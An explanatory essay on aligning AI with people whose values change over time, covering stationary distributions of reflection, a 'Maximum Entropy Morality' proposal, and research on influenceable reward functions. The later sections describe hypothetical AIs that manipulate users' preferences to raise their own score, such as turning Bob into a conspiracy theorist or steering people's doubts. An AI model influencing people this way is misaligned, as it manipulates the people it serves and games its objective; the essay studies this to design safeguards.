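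Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on idealized values Forethought cites, asks what could make one way of reflecting the right one. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who tells him that some incomprehensible pattern of light is far more valuable than a world of happy puppies. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but he still sees no fact that settles whether the process improved his values or replaced them. He could choose a process using his present preferences, but these may conflict or be mistaken. Using his idealized preferences would be circular, since brainwashing can also produce people who approve of having been brainwashed.

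The same problem arises before anyone computes a stationary distribution, because someone must decide which changes count as reflection and which as damage. It arises again when choosing between the rules for acting. In the fund example, loyal people would want bargaining, with the money left unspent if there is no deal, while impartial people would want the largest share to decide. A vote among the states on which rule to use would itself need a rule for counting the votes.

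Carlsmith concludes that a person's possible future selves can advise that person but have no authority over them. Even if these selves disagree widely, they may agree on what to avoid. He doubts, for example, that many of his would want to spend their lives eating bricks. On this view, a person has good reason to distrust an outlook that has almost no weight in any reasonable model of their reflection. A 0.78 share for impartiality is a much weaker reason to act on it.

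### Acting while reflection continues

If reflection ends at a fixed point, an AI can in principle wait until the person has finished. An ergodic process never finishes unless it ends in a single absorbing state. Without one, whenever the AI acts, it acts for someone who would have gone on to change their mind. In the example, an impartial person starts to doubt after 50 steps on average, and in the long run spends 22% of the time in states other than impartiality.

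Here the shares have a direct use. If the AI makes a permanent choice that only impartial people would endorse, the person will endorse it for 78% of a very long future, compared with 19% for a choice that only loyal people would endorse. The person has to live with the decision, so they have a reason to care about this difference, whatever they think of the values themselves.

But real people don't have a very long future. The next table shows how someone who is loyal now can expect to spend the steps ahead.

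| Period | Loyal | Impartial |
|---|---|---|
| Next 26 steps | 67% | 28% |
| Next 100 steps | 38% | 58% |
| Long run | 19% | 78% |

Someone with 26 steps of reflection left would mostly approve of a loyal choice, and someone with 100 left would mostly approve of an impartial one. For both people, a forecast from their present state is more useful than the stationary distribution. If the choice is easy to reverse, the AI doesn't need the forecast or the stationary distribution, because it can follow the person's present view and change course if that view changes.

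Proposals to use the stationary distribution of reflection as a target for an AI are hard to find. Carroll and colleagues mention a 2022 paper by Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern that recommends aiming for stationary preferences, but "stationary" there means that the preferences stay the same, not that changing preferences have a stationary distribution.

The closest proposal is probably *Maximum Entropy Morality*. It describes an AI that would keep a probability distribution over moral theories and would not expect the distribution to narrow to a single answer. When new moral evidence or arguments arrive, the AI would make the smallest change to the distribution that accounts for them. Suppose it gives 60% to a morality of loyalty, 10% to an intermediate view and 30% to an impartial one, and new arguments justify raising the impartial view to 50%. The other two keep their ratio of six to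 one, so they fall to about 43% and 7%.

These probabilities are degrees of belief, and without new evidence they should not change. In the three-state example, by contrast, a loyal person has a 77% chance of being impartial after 100 steps whether or not they have learned anything. The essay counts such movement as "drift", an error that the system should detect and correct. It argues that future people should be able to trace every change in values back through a series of good reasons. A stationary distribution that results from random doubts would fail this test.

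The AI in this proposal also protects the conditions under which people can keep reflecting, but it does not run the reflection or impose its result. The essay suggests constraints such as keeping major choices reversible, preserving many independent moral agents, guaranteeing basic rights to everyone who now has moral standing, and leaving room for people to pursue values that others find unconvincing. It contrasts this approach with the *long reflection*, a proposed period of debate after which humanity would settle on final values and act on them. In the essay's proposal, reflection has no final stage, so the AI never has to choose when to interrupt it. Disputes about what counts as moral evidence remain, and the essay deliberately leaves them open.

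### Influence over the process

An AI that talks with people while they reflect can change the probabilities it is supposed to follow. Suppose that one in a hundred loyal people starts to doubt at each step, instead of five, because the AI reassures the other four. The long-run share for loyalty rises from 0.19 to 0.54, and the share for impartiality falls from 0.78 to 0.45. The AI now has a loyal majority to serve, though it hasn't offered anyone a new argument for loyalty. Conventions under constant noise also depend on how often people make mistakes, but here the agent that benefits from the outcome can change how often people start to doubt.

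Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which the AI can affect the person's preferences. At each step, the person is in some "cognitive state", which includes everything that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions. The AI's action helps determine the next state. Carroll and colleagues note that once the AI's policy is fixed, the whole system is a Markov chain. They don't discuss its long-run distribution, but when one exists, changing the policy can change it.

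In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but at +100 once he believes them. If the AI maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, influencing him scores −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, while doing nothing scores 0. So an AI that plans at least three steps ahead makes Bob a conspiracy theorist. If the AI uses only Bob's initial ratings, it can lock him into his initial views. An AI that met him as a believer would keep him one even if he later had doubts.

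"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for an AI that can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy, and finds that each either permits harmful influence or makes the AI too cautious. It groups coherent extrapolated volition with the objectives that privilege one set of preferences, which work only if someone can identify the right set.

One of the eight objectives, "natural shifts", is close to the rule of weighting each state's verdict. It weights each set of preferences at each step by the probability that the person would have had it then without the AI. If the person's reflection without the AI is ergodic, these weights approach its stationary distribution. The weights depend only on what would have happened without the AI, so the AI can no longer gain by changing them.

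Acting on someone's natural preferences can still move them to a state that their natural reflection would never have reached, and the wishes they have in that state then get no weight. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would make him unhappy. Left alone, he never tries, so his ambition keeps all the weight. The AI therefore pushes him into writing poetry and keeps him there, even though he now hates it and rates each further step at −10.

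A designer might instead require the AI to leave the long-run shares as they were. That would be too weak, because an AI could slow every change of outlook without moving the shares. Another of the eight objectives prevents this by requiring the probabilities of whole sequences of preferences to match those without the AI. In most of the examples, doing nothing is then the only acceptable policy. The objective would also rule out help that people want, such as teaching or therapy, whenever that help affected their preferences.

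Both remedies require a forecast of how people would have changed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to define in practice, and they expect most deployed systems to affect preferences whether or not anyone intends it. Forethought expects people to reflect with the help of superintelligent advisers that differ in training and personality, and suggests that many would, as politicians do, choose advisers who share their outlook. Such advisers would probably make people less likely to leave their initial outlook, so it would matter for longer.

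*Maximum Entropy Morality* would forbid the AI to manipulate people and would have independent checkers verify where moral evidence came from. A permanent log of every change would let people undo changes that turned out to be mistakes. These measures could expose fabricated evidence, but selective evidence is harder to detect, because a log of the arguments someone heard from an AI does not include the ones they would have heard without it.
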